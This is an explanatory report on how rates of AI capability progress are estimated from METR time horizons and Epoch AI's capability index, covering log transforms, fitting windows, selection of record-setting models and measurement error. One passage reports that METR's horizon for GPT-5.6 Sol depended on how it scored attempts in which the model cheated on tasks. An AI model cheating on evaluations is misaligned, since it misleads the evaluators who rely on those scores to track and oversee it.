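# How the Rate of AI Capability Progress Is Estimated: Log Transforms, Fitting Windows and the Number of Observations

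## What a rate of AI capability progress is

The rate of AI capability progress is the speed at which the scores of AI models rise with time. To estimate it, researchers first give each model a capability index, a single number that summarises its performance on many tasks or benchmarks. They then plot these numbers against the models' release dates and fit a straight line, whose slope is the rate. Claims that AI capabilities double every four months, or that progress has sped up by 90%, are based on such slopes, which are usually fitted to data from a few dozen models or fewer.

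Two indices come up often in public discussion. METR, a nonprofit that tests how much AI systems can do on their own, publishes the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which statistically combines dozens of benchmarks to place models on one scale.

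Even one index can yield several rates. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) lists three doubling times for the time horizon: 196.5 days, 130.8 days and 88.6 days. All three are legitimate calculations that use the same method but include models from different start dates. The best model in the table, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of 320 minutes. After a year at the slowest rate, the best model would have a horizon of about 19 hours, and after a year at the fastest it would have one of about 93 hours. METR corrected a mistake in the underlying scores in March 2026, but the rates still differed afterwards. The writer Dror Poleg, who charts METR's results, later listed doubling times of about 188 days over all years and 129 days since 2023.

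### The time horizon

To measure time horizons, METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. Where nobody has a usable time, METR uses an estimate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. Its examples range from spotting which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds, to speeding up a financial backtesting tool with custom graphics-card code, which takes eight hours. The January 2026 suite has 228 tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2026 paper that builds on the horizon trend, breaks them down into 157 from HCAST, a collection of software and reasoning tasks, five research-engineering problems from RE-Bench, and 66 software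 actions that take under a minute.

Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR records each attempt as a success or a failure. For each model separately, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1:

p(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the human time for the task, and the fit estimates h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 60 minutes and β is 1, with natural logarithms. The curve then gives a 50% chance of success at one hour, 80% at 15 minutes and 20% at four hours. Kwa and colleagues reported similar values for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in an early version of their paper, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of around 15 minutes.

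The time horizon is a rough measure of task difficulty, though people often misread it as the time for which an AI system can work unattended. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Since May 2026 METR has warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. By November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were describing those capabilities as harder and harder to measure.

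### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index deals with a different nuisance, which is that a benchmark only tells models apart for a short while. Two models that both score 0% may differ enormously, and so may two that both score 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by stitching benchmarks together. They assumed that every model m has one capability C and every benchmark b one difficulty D, much as Epoch AI likens them to the ratings of chess players and chess puzzles, and that the expected score is

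score(m, b) = σ(α · (C − D))

where α is a slope particular to the benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Psychologists use the same kind of formula, under the name item response theory, to compare students who sat different exams. The original study fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks; Epoch AI has since raised the number of benchmarks to 41.

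Epoch AI compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty but different slopes (α), WeirdML at 0.08 and ARC-AGI at 0.21. A model at 140 on the index should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. A model at 150 should score higher on ARC-AGI, with 72% against 59% on WeirdML. The steeper benchmark separates models of middling ability sharply but is uninformative outside that range, while the shallower one covers a wider range with less precision.

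Only the difference C − D enters the formula, so adding ten to every capability and every difficulty changes no predicted score. Neither does doubling them all and halving every α. The data therefore cannot determine where zero lies or how large a point is, so Epoch AI fixes both by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. A single ECI value means nothing in isolation, as Epoch AI points out, but differences between models are meaningful, and so is a change in the slope.

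Both indices come from logistic curves, and the important difference is how they determine a task's difficulty. METR uses the time the task takes humans, which gives the horizon a natural unit, minutes. Epoch AI infers difficulty from which models pass and which fail. Neither uses release dates to produce the scores. Those are used only in the next step, to estimate the trend over time.

### Fitting the slope

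That step is almost always ordinary least squares. Write x for a model's release date and y for its score, or for the logarithm of its score. The method picks the line that makes the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points as small as possible, and the slope of that line is

b = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages and the sums run over all models. Kwa and colleagues used the logarithm of the time horizon as y and obtained a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. For the ECI, y is usually the score itself.

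The calculation can be done by hand for five imaginary models released six months apart, with horizons of 4, 4, 16, 64 and 64 minutes. Base-2 logarithms are convenient because an increase of one unit is one doubling of the horizon.

| Month (x) | Horizon, minutes | y = log₂ of horizon | x − x̄ | y − ȳ | Product | (x − x̄)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 | −12 | −2 | 24 | 144 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | −6 | −2 | 12 | 36 |
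| 12 | 16 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 | 64 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 12 | 36 |
| 24 | 64 | 6 | 12 | 2 | 24 | 144 |
| Sum | | | | | 72 | 360 |

The slope is 72/360, or 0.2 doublings a month, which is one doubling every five months. The formula weights each model in proportion to its distance from the average date, so the earliest and latest models affect the slope most. The model at month 12 falls exactly on the average date and doesn't affect the slope. Its horizon could be 1 minute or 1,000 minutes, and the estimated doubling time would still be five months.

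### Units and conversions

Published rates come in three units. For an index without a natural zero, the usual one is points a year. Epoch AI reports that the ECI frontier, meaning the best score to date, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through intermediate steps before they answer), against 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. For the time horizon people quote either a doubling time or a factor a year. If b is the slope of the natural logarithm per day, then

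doubling time in days = ln 2 / b ≈ 0.693 / b

factor a year = 2^(365 / doubling time in days)

METR's three doubling times convert as follows.

| Doubling time (days) | Slope of natural log, per year | Doublings a year | Factor a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196.5 | 1.29 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| 130.8 | 1.93 | 2.8 | 6.9 |
| 88.6 | 2.86 | 4.1 | 17.4 |

The choice of unit changes how big a difference looks, because halving the doubling time squares the yearly factor. When METR enlarged its task suite, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and METR described progress as 20% more rapid. The doubling time was about a fifth shorter, but the slope was 26% higher and the yearly factor had risen by half, from 4.6 to 6.9. A statement that progress is "x% faster" therefore needs to name the quantity that rose by x%. In the rest of this report, that quantity is the slope.

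Conversions between the two indices are approximate. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's horizons and found that the natural logarithm of the horizon rises by about 3.69 for each unit of capability. They measured frontier progress at 0.55 units a year on their original scale, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67, so the horizon grows by a factor of e^(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6, each year. This implies a doubling time of 4.1 months, though they give around five months in their main text and four in a footnote. On the present ECI scale, Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that five points matched about one doubling of the horizon when the index launched. Fourteen points a year would then be 2.8 doublings, or one every 130 days, almost exactly METR's figure since 2023. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rule of thumb came from comparing ECI scores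 with METR's horizons.

### Fitted rates and endpoint rates

A quicker way to estimate the rate is to use only the first and last models. In METR's January table, GPT-4, released on 14 March 2023, has a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, has a horizon of 320 minutes. That is a 91-fold increase, or 6.5 doublings, in 986 days, so the horizon doubled about every 151 days. METR's fitted line since 2023 gives a doubling time of 131 days.

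Such a gap also appears with the five imaginary models. Their horizons rise from 4 minutes to 64, which is four doublings in 24 months, so the endpoint method gives six months per doubling where least squares gave five. This is because the second model made no advance on the first, and that flat start lowers the early end of the fitted line and makes it steeper. METR's data also start flat. The version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released on 6 November 2023 has a horizon of 3.6 minutes, practically unchanged from the version released eight months earlier. A least-squares line through both versions of GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 February 2025, 60 minutes), o3 (16 April 2025, 121 minutes), GPT-5 (7 August 2025, 214 minutes) and Claude Opus 4.5 gives a doubling time of about 137 days. Without the November 2023 version, the doubling time returns to 151 days.

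The endpoint method is easy to check on a calculator, but it depends entirely on two scores. METR's 95% interval for the first GPT-4 runs from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes. Moving that score across its interval, with everything else fixed, changes the endpoint doubling time from 129 days to 178. A fit depends on more models, though the weights in the worked example suggest that it does not depend on them equally.

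### Who uses these rates

Forecasters are the most obvious users. Kwa and colleagues extended their trend and estimated that AI systems would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario AI 2027, has called METR's measure the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable systems. Such forecasts depend heavily on which of METR's three doubling times is used. Claude Opus 4.5 was about five doublings short of a working month. Counted from its release, those doublings would be complete in February 2027 at 88.6 days each, or in July 2028 at 196.5 days each.

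AI developers have begun to use rates too. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, includes a threshold that refers to a doubling in the pace of progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces a comment by Ajeya Cotra of METR, who took the findings to mean that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold.

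## Which models count as observations, and how errors in their scores reach the rate

Including the November 2023 version of GPT-4 in the previous section's six-model fit shortened the estimated doubling time from 151 days to 137. A rule that admits only models that set a new record keeps this one because its horizon was 0.1 minutes longer than its predecessor's, a difference that chance could easily produce.

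### Four ways to prepare a series

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which compares trend curves on four capability measures, tested how much such rules matter by preparing every dataset in four ways. The first, the usual method at both Epoch AI and METR, keeps only models that scored strictly higher than every earlier release. The second, "named releases", keeps the mainline numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record, and omits minor variants. The other two have one value per day instead of one per model. "Daily max" carries the best score forward until a new record arrives, and "daily interpolated" joins consecutive records with straight lines.

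The five imaginary models from the previous section had horizons of 4, 4, 16, 64 and 64 minutes and came out at six-month intervals. Their doubling time depends on how the data are prepared, as follows.

| Series | What enters the fit | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Record-setters | Models at months 0, 12 and 18 | 4.7 |
| Named releases | All five models | 5.0 |
| Daily max, up to month 24 | 4 minutes for a year, then 16 and 64 for six months each | 4.6 |
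| Daily interpolated, up to month 18 | Straight lines between the three records | 4.8 |

The differences are small here, and Epoch AI also found that its main conclusions held in all four versions. But the daily-max doubling time depends heavily on when the series ends. If it ends at month 18, the day the first 64-minute model appears, that model contributes one day of data and the doubling time is 6.7 months. If the series runs six months longer without any progress, the doubling time falls to 4.6 months, because the 64-minute score then makes up a quarter of the series.

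Daily max can also overstate the rate of progress when releases become more frequent. Suppose the best model that developers could build improves steadily by 12 points a year. They release a model at months 0, 12 and 24, and then one every two months until month 48. Each model's score lies exactly on this 12-point line at release, but between releases the best public score stays flat while the technology keeps improving. The public score lags by an average of six months of progress during the first two years and one month during the last two. Because the average lag shrinks by five months, a line fitted to the daily values rises by 13.5 points a year. Epoch AI introduced daily interpolation to avoid this effect, and in this example it gives 12 points a year.

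A fit with one point per model also gives 12 points in this example. Each release counts as one observation, so a period with many releases influences the line more than a period of equal length with few. Release frequency can therefore affect the fit when the true trend is not straight.

For its January 2026 update, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It left out the others because developers had withdrawn them, because they needed large changes to the software that lets a model use tools, or because they were so far from the frontier at release that METR thought them unlikely to change the trend. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR put the speed-up in Anthropic's progress at 1.9 times, compared with the 1.7 Anthropic had reported, because METR included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

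### Why records are not independent observations

Standard formulas for the uncertainty of a slope assume that the errors in the observations are independent. A series of record-setting models violates this assumption, because a model enters the series only if it scores higher than every earlier model.

An extreme case is ten models of identical ability whose scores differ only by chance. The first is a record automatically. The second has a one-in-two chance of beating it, the third a one-in-three chance of beating both, and so on. The expected number of records is

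1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10 ≈ 2.9

Each of these records is higher than the one before, so a line through them slopes upwards. A researcher who saw only the records could not tell that nothing had improved.

A series that includes only record-setting models favors those whose scores benefited from luck. If a new model's true horizon equals the current record, it enters the series only if its measurement error is positive. When errors are normally distributed, the positive ones average about 0.8 standard errors. In a note on the limitations of the time horizon, METR gives the usual 95% interval as a factor of about two in each direction, so the standard error is about half a doubling. The measured horizons of such models would then be about a third too long on average. This estimate is probably somewhat too high, because all models attempt the same tasks, which makes comparisons between them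 more precise than their individual intervals suggest.

If every record were too high by the same proportion, the slope would be correct. The slope becomes too steep when luck inflates later records more than earlier ones, which happens as more models compete for each record. The best of two equally able models has an expected error of 0.56 standard errors, and the best of eight has 1.42. Going from two competitors to eight would therefore inflate the last record by about 0.4 doublings more than the first. Over two years at METR's post-2023 rate, which is 5.6 doublings, that would add about 8% to a rate calculated from the endpoints.

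A very lucky record score can also keep later, truly better models out of the series, because they may not beat it. A series of named releases avoids this problem but requires a judgement about which models are mainline.

Models can also share an origin. In November 2026 METR published a graph of Anthropic's progress on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) noticed that two unreleased models on the graph had the same dates as public ones and took them to be checkpoints of the same underlying models, saved at different stages of training. If that is right, the graph has more points than separate models.

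### Errors that shift the line and errors that tilt it

Selection aside, every score contains measurement error, and there is an exact rule for how much of it reaches the rate. The least-squares formula is linear in the scores. If e is the error in each score, or in its logarithm when the fit uses logarithms, then

measured slope = true slope + Σ(x − x̄)e / Σ(x − x̄)²

The last term is the slope of a line fitted to the errors. If all models have the same error, this slope is zero, because the differences between the release dates and their average sum to zero. If the errors rise with release date, the measured rate is too high.

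METR's use of the geometric mean to average human task times is an example of a mostly shared error. METR estimates that the arithmetic mean would have raised the averages by about 25%. If every task lengthened by the same 25%, every model's horizon would rise by log₂ 1.25, or 0.32 doublings, and the doubling time wouldn't change.

An error of the same size, a 20% cut in a horizon, is a change of log₂ 0.8, or −0.32 doublings. When it affects only Claude Opus 4.5, the last model in the previous section's fits, it has these effects.

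| Fit | Doubling time before the cut (days) | After (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Six models, March 2023 to November 2025 | 137 | 140 |
| First and last of these models only | 151 | 159 |
| The four models released in 2025 | 120 | 138 |

The cut barely changes the slope of the long fit, but it lowers the slope of the 2025 fit by 13%, because that fit has fewer points and they cover only nine months.

For the same reason, METR trusts its long-run trend more than its estimates of recent acceleration. Its tasks range in length over a factor of roughly 10,000, or 13 doublings. If METR overestimated the length of longer tasks, with the error growing gradually to a factor of two, it would have measured 13 doublings where there were really 12, an error of about 8%. But METR's Tom Cunningham points out that most of the longer tasks have only an estimated length, not a human baseline. If the whole error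 were in those tasks, METR might have measured three doublings near the frontier where there were really two, which would make the recent rate 50% too high.

The choice of tasks can also change the slope of the trend line. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the original task suite, notes that frontier models' time horizons were between one and four hours in 2025, a range in which METR had just 14 tasks. Many tasks of about that length were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning problems, which developers were training their models on anyway. If models improve faster on such tasks than on comparable work in other subjects, the gap grows with each release and the measured rate is too high for AI capabilities in general, though it may still be correct for this kind of task. The critique also suggests that METR's logistic curve produces the exponential trend almost by construction.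 A METR employee replied that a quite different curve also gave an exponential trend, and attributed the trend to task lengths spread evenly on a logarithmic scale and raw scores that rise roughly linearly. This reply seems right about the curve, but it doesn't address the choice of subjects.

### METR's correction of March 2026

The 20% cut in the table matches the largest reduction METR made on 3 March 2026, when it corrected a mistake that had lengthened the 50% horizons of recent models. The horizons of earlier models changed less. A note METR published later that month explains the mistake and tests other choices in the method.

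METR's software was supposed to find the values of h and β that made the observed successes and failures most likely. But it also included a regularisation term, a penalty on β², that pushed β down and made every success curve too shallow. This lengthened the estimated horizons of strong models and shortened those of weak ones. Take a strong model that succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, and suppose the data fix the curve at that point. Its 50% horizon is 4^(1/β) hours, which is 4 hours if β is 1 and about 4.7 hours if β is 0.9. For a weak model that succeeds on 20% of one-hour tasks, the same change in β shortens the horizon from 15 minutes to about 13. Since the strong models are mostly the recent ones, the mistake made progress look faster than it was.

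METR then examined the effects of other reasonable choices. Its note focuses on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon, at 11 hours 59 minutes.

| Change to the method | Effect on the 50% horizon | In doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the regularisation penalty | Up to −20%, recent models | Up to −0.32 |
| Treating every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success | 12 hours to 9 hours, Opus 4.6 | −0.42 |
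| Using another success curve | Up to −35%, recent models | Up to −0.62 |
| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | −10% to −15%, recent models | −0.15 to −0.23 |
| Using private tasks only | 11 h 59 min to 7 h 11 min, Opus 4.6 | −0.74 |
| Correcting for noise in task lengths | 11 h 59 min to 7 h 38 min, Opus 4.6 | −0.65 |
| Correcting for noise and using private tasks only | 11 h 59 min to 5 h 20 min, Opus 4.6 | −1.17 |

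The test with short tasks has the oddest result of these, because it improves the model's results but lowers its horizon by a quarter. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks. A logistic curve assigns almost no probability to such failures, so fitting them makes the curve shallower, and it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without the failures, the curve is steeper and reaches 50% at nine hours.

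One alternative success curve deals with this problem by capping the probability of success at 99.5%, so that no task is certain. Others approach 100% more slowly than the logistic curve, or are fitted by minimising squared errors, which makes a few surprising failures less influential. METR also tried methods that assume no particular formula, such as a moving average. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizons from reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5, and the 80% horizons by a factor of two. METR compared the methods by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. A logistic curve with the same β for every model gave the most accurate predictions. This suggests that estimating a separate β for each model, as METR's published method does, adds more noise than information.

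Removing the 34 public tasks from the set of 228 changes most models' horizons by 5–10%, but it cuts Opus 4.6's by 40%, almost entirely because of the public research-engineering problems in RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of these problems, which Opus 4.5 never solved. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench ones. METR suspects that the drop reflects noise, since a handful of tasks can change a horizon this much.

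In its note, METR is least certain about noise in task lengths. It estimates that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. Many of the longest tasks in the suite therefore probably have overestimated lengths, which lengthens the horizons of the models that solve them. To gauge the effect, METR added noise to the task lengths, observed how the horizons changed, and extrapolated backwards to no noise. This lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36% but barely changed those of models before Opus 4.5. METR stresses that this calculation is fragile. Adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes had no effect on Opus 4.6's horizon and sometimes more than doubled it.

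The effects of these changes can't simply be added together. For example, the different success curves gave much more similar results once METR had corrected for noise. But most of the changes shorten recent 50% horizons and leave older ones roughly the same, so they lower the recent rate. Lowering the last model's horizon by 1.17 doublings, the size of the last error in the table, would lengthen the doubling time from 137 days to 149 in the six-model fit, and from 120 days to 230 in the fit to the four models of 2025. A claim about the long-run trend can withstand an error of that size, but a claim that progress sped up within the last year may not.

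METR's 95% intervals generally contain the alternative results, though mainly because the intervals are so wide. For each model, METR repeatedly draws random samples of task families, tasks and attempts, and refits the curve to each sample. The intervals therefore reflect uncertainty from the choice of tasks in the suite, which METR considers the largest source of uncertainty. They don't translate directly into an interval for the slope, because models that attempt the same tasks share part of that uncertainty.

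### When models reach the limit of the test

To locate a 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the model solves and tasks that it fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, none of which is longer than 30 hours, so the results only weakly limited how high its horizon could be. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the 95% interval for this horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or well over a year of progress at METR's post-2023 rate. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 may be real or a statistical artefact.

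In June 2026 METR reported a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. METR didn't consider the figures robust. At 11.3 hours, the model falls just short of Opus 4.6, so a series limited to record-setting models would exclude it. At 71 hours it is 2.6 doublings ahead of Opus 4.6, and at 270 hours it is 4.5 doublings ahead. The scoring rule therefore determines both whether the model counts as an observation and how much it raises the end of the fitted line.

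METR responded to the ceiling with new tasks. Kinniment and colleagues published the results on 20 November 2026, along with robustness checks, an appendix on how they estimated task difficulty, and a new capability index, the MCI, which they model separately from the time horizon. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

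Longer tasks should help with the upper limit, because strong models can still fail them. But they also make the estimates depend more on task lengths that are hard to establish, since few people will spend weeks on a task to provide a baseline. Any error in those lengths affects the newest models most, which changes the slope of the fitted line. If models are equally far behind on open-ended tasks at every date, including those tasks lowers the index without changing its slope, but if the gap is widening, a suite of only automatically scored tasks overstates the rate.

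## What taking logarithms does to a fitted rate

The doubling times given so far all come from fits to the logarithm of the time horizon. A fit to the horizon itself would give a rate in minutes a year, but no single rate describes the whole period well. METR's measured horizon rises by 117 minutes a year from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, but by 355 minutes a year over the last three and a half months, from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5.

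### Constant percentage growth

The table gives the rise between pairs of models in both units, using the horizons in METR's January 2026 update.

| Period | Minutes a year | Doublings a year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (March 2023 to February 2025) | 29 | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 (February to November 2025) | 348 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 (August to November 2025) | 355 | 1.9 |
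| GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 (whole period) | 117 | 2.4 |

Progress from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 looks three times as fast as progress over the whole period when measured in minutes, but slower when measured in doublings, because going from 214 minutes to 320 is an increase of only about 50%.

A log transform replaces each horizon h by its logarithm. If the logarithms lie on a straight line with a slope of b doublings a year, then

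log₂ h = a + b·t, and therefore h = 2^a · 2^(b·t)

where t is the time in years. Moving s years along the line multiplies h by 2^(b·s), whatever the starting date and however long the horizon was at the start. A straight line in logs is therefore growth by a constant percentage, while the yearly gain in minutes keeps getting larger.

A straight line fitted to values in minutes can also give impossible results. The least-squares line through the six models used earlier (two versions of GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5) rises by 101 minutes a year, and its value on the day OpenAI released GPT-4 is −44 minutes.

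Ratios of time horizons are meaningful because the scale has a true zero, which means no time in any unit. Switching from minutes to hours divides every horizon by 60, which subtracts 5.9 from every base-2 logarithm and does not change the slope. ECI points have no true zero and percentage scores have a ceiling, so their logarithms need separate treatment.

### Reading a log slope

The slope of a line fitted to the natural logarithm of the horizon is close to the yearly growth rate only when growth is slow. A slope of 0.05 a year means growth of 5.1% a year. A slope of 1.39 a year multiplies the horizon by e^1.39, or about 4, so the horizon grows by about 300% a year, not 139%.

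METR's original doubling time of seven months means growth of 228% a year, or a factor of 3.3, which *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January update, also gives. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) correctly convert the doubling time to growth of "over 200%" a year, but then conclude that AI systems become over three times more capable each year, and over 1,000 times within six years. The tripling applies to the length of task that a model completes with a fixed probability, which is 80% in their projection. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of one hour and a success curve with β = 1. Multiplying both its 50% and its 80% horizon by 3.3 less than triples its success rates, which rise from 50% to 77% on one-hour tasks and from 20% to 45% on four-hour tasks.

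Every exponential bends upward when plotted on a linear axis in minutes, so people are wrong to read the bend as a sign that progress has sped up. On a logarithmic axis, growth at a constant percentage rate is a straight line. A curve that bends upward there is growing faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before.

### How the choice of scale weights the models

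Least squares minimises the sum of squared errors, and taking logarithms changes the relative size of those errors. Suppose a curve misses Opus 4.5 by 10% and the first GPT-4 by a factor of two. In minutes, the errors are 32 and 3.5, with squares of 1,024 and 12. In doublings, they are 0.14 and 1, with squares of 0.02 and 1. A fit in minutes therefore gives far more weight to the error on Opus 4.5 than to the error on GPT-4.

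Fitting an exponential directly to the minutes means finding the starting value and doubling time that give the smallest sum of squared errors. For the six models, this gives a doubling time of 143 days, compared with 137 for the straight line fitted to the logs. Moving one score to either end of its 95% interval while keeping the others fixed shows that this agreement is partly luck.

| Scores used | Doubling time, fit in logs (days) | Doubling time, fit in minutes (days) |
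|---|---|---|
| METR's central estimates | 137 | 143 |
| First GPT-4 at 1.6 minutes | 122 | 143 |
| First GPT-4 at 6.9 minutes | 153 | 143 |
| Opus 4.5 at 170 minutes | 146 | 243 |
| Opus 4.5 at 729 minutes | 126 | 70 |

The fit in minutes depends almost entirely on the 2025 models, and a plausible error in the last model's measurement can halve the estimated doubling time or lengthen it by 70%. The fit in logs depends more evenly on all the models, but this means it also gives full weight to very weak ones. Kwa and colleagues put GPT-2, released in 2019, at 2 seconds. Measuring it at 3 seconds instead would change its logarithm by 0.58 doublings, as much as changing Opus 4.5 from 320 minutes to 480.

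GPT-2 is an awkward model to rely on because it couldn't run METR's agent software, so Kwa and colleagues assigned it a score of zero on all the longer tasks. Some of the short tasks are multiple-choice, where a guess is right a quarter of the time, and the success curve doesn't account for guessing. Kwa and colleagues found that removing the assigned zeros had a negligible effect and judged that guessing didn't meaningfully affect their results. Still, the short measurements need to be accurate, because on a log scale a proportional error in a time of seconds matters as much as the same proportional error in a time of hours.

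### Whether errors are proportional

Ordinary least squares makes the best use of the data when all observations have errors of about the same size. The log scale is therefore better if a typical error is a fixed percentage of the horizon, and the minute scale is better if it is a fixed number of minutes. METR's intervals can be used to check directly which is the case.

| Model | Horizon (minutes) | 95% interval | Width in minutes | Width in doublings |
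|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 | 5.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 32 to 106 | 74 | 1.7 |
| o3 | 121 | 74 to 201 | 127 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 117 to 480 | 363 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 170 to 729 | 559 | 2.1 |

The last interval is about a hundred times as wide as the first when measured in minutes, but the two are equally wide when measured in doublings. This is good evidence for taking logarithms over this range.

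One source of error, the measurement of task length, is also proportional to the length itself. In its March note on modelling choices, METR (2026) treated each measured task length as the true length multiplied by a random factor. It found that this described repeated human attempts reasonably well, with no clear sign that the spread of the factor changed with task length.

This pattern does not hold near the top of the task suite. The interval for Opus 4.6 is 3.7 doublings wide and extends much further above the estimate than below it. A fit that weights Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 equally therefore gives Opus 4.6 too much influence. The usual remedy is weighted least squares, which gives less weight to less certain observations. Kwa and colleagues found that weighting made little difference to their trend, but their data ended in early 2025, before models came near the top of the suite.

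Others drop the uncertain models altogether. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of coding agents and the software business, fits straight lines to log horizons and, following METR's rule, leaves out every model measured above 16 hours. This pulls the end of the line down slightly, because if two models both have a true horizon of 16 hours, the rule keeps the one whose horizon was measured too low and drops the one whose horizon was measured too high.

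### Converting a forecast back into hours

A line fitted in logs predicts the average logarithm of the horizon. Turning that prediction back into minutes doesn't give the average horizon. Take three equally likely outcomes of 50, 100 and 200 minutes. Their logarithms average to the logarithm of 100, which is also the median, but the outcomes themselves average 117. Statisticians call this gap retransformation bias. If the errors in natural logs are normally distributed with standard deviation s, then

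mean = median × e^(s²/2)

METR's figures for noise in task lengths indicate how large the gap can be. For a single human attempt, s is 0.78, so the average measured time is 36% above the median. For researchers' guesses, s is 1.05, so the average guess is 74% above the true length, even though a guess is as likely to be too low as too high. METR takes the geometric mean of human times, which averages them in logs and so keeps the result near the median.

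In 1983 the statistician Naihua Duan proposed a correction that doesn't assume normal errors. It converts each residual (the distance between an observation and the line) from logs into a ratio, averages the ratios, and multiplies the forecast by that average. For the six models, the ratios of actual to fitted horizon are 1.67, 0.52, 0.77, 1.21, 1.20 and 1.04, which average 1.07. The line fitted to the logs predicts a horizon of about 33 hours one year after the release of Opus 4.5. Duan's correction raises this to 35 hours, while the formula for normal errors, with s estimated from the same residuals, gives 36 hours. With only six residuals, the difference between the two corrections means little.

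The correction multiplies the forecast by the same factor at every date, so the doubling time stays at 137 days. A factor of 1.07 to 1.11 equals only two to three weeks of progress. Constant factors also have a small effect in Kwa and colleagues' extrapolation from OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes, to a horizon of one working month. Halving o1's horizon would delay the date by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

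The fitted doubling time applies to both the mean and the median only if the spread of the errors stays the same. If the typical error grows from 0.54 doublings to 0.94, as the intervals for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 suggest, and errors are normal on the log scale, the ratio of the mean to the median rises from 1.07 to 1.24. The mean then grows by about 0.2 doublings more than the median.

Uncertainty about the slope has a much larger effect. If METR's doubling times since 2023 (131 days) and since 2024 (89 days) are equally likely to be right, the horizon grows either 331-fold or about 5,250-fold in three years. The average of these is about 2,800, roughly twice the midpoint on a log scale. The average also grows 12-fold in the first year and 16-fold in the third, although each path is a straight line on a log scale. A forecast that reports the mean of many simulated paths can therefore bend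 upward on a log scale even when none of the paths does.

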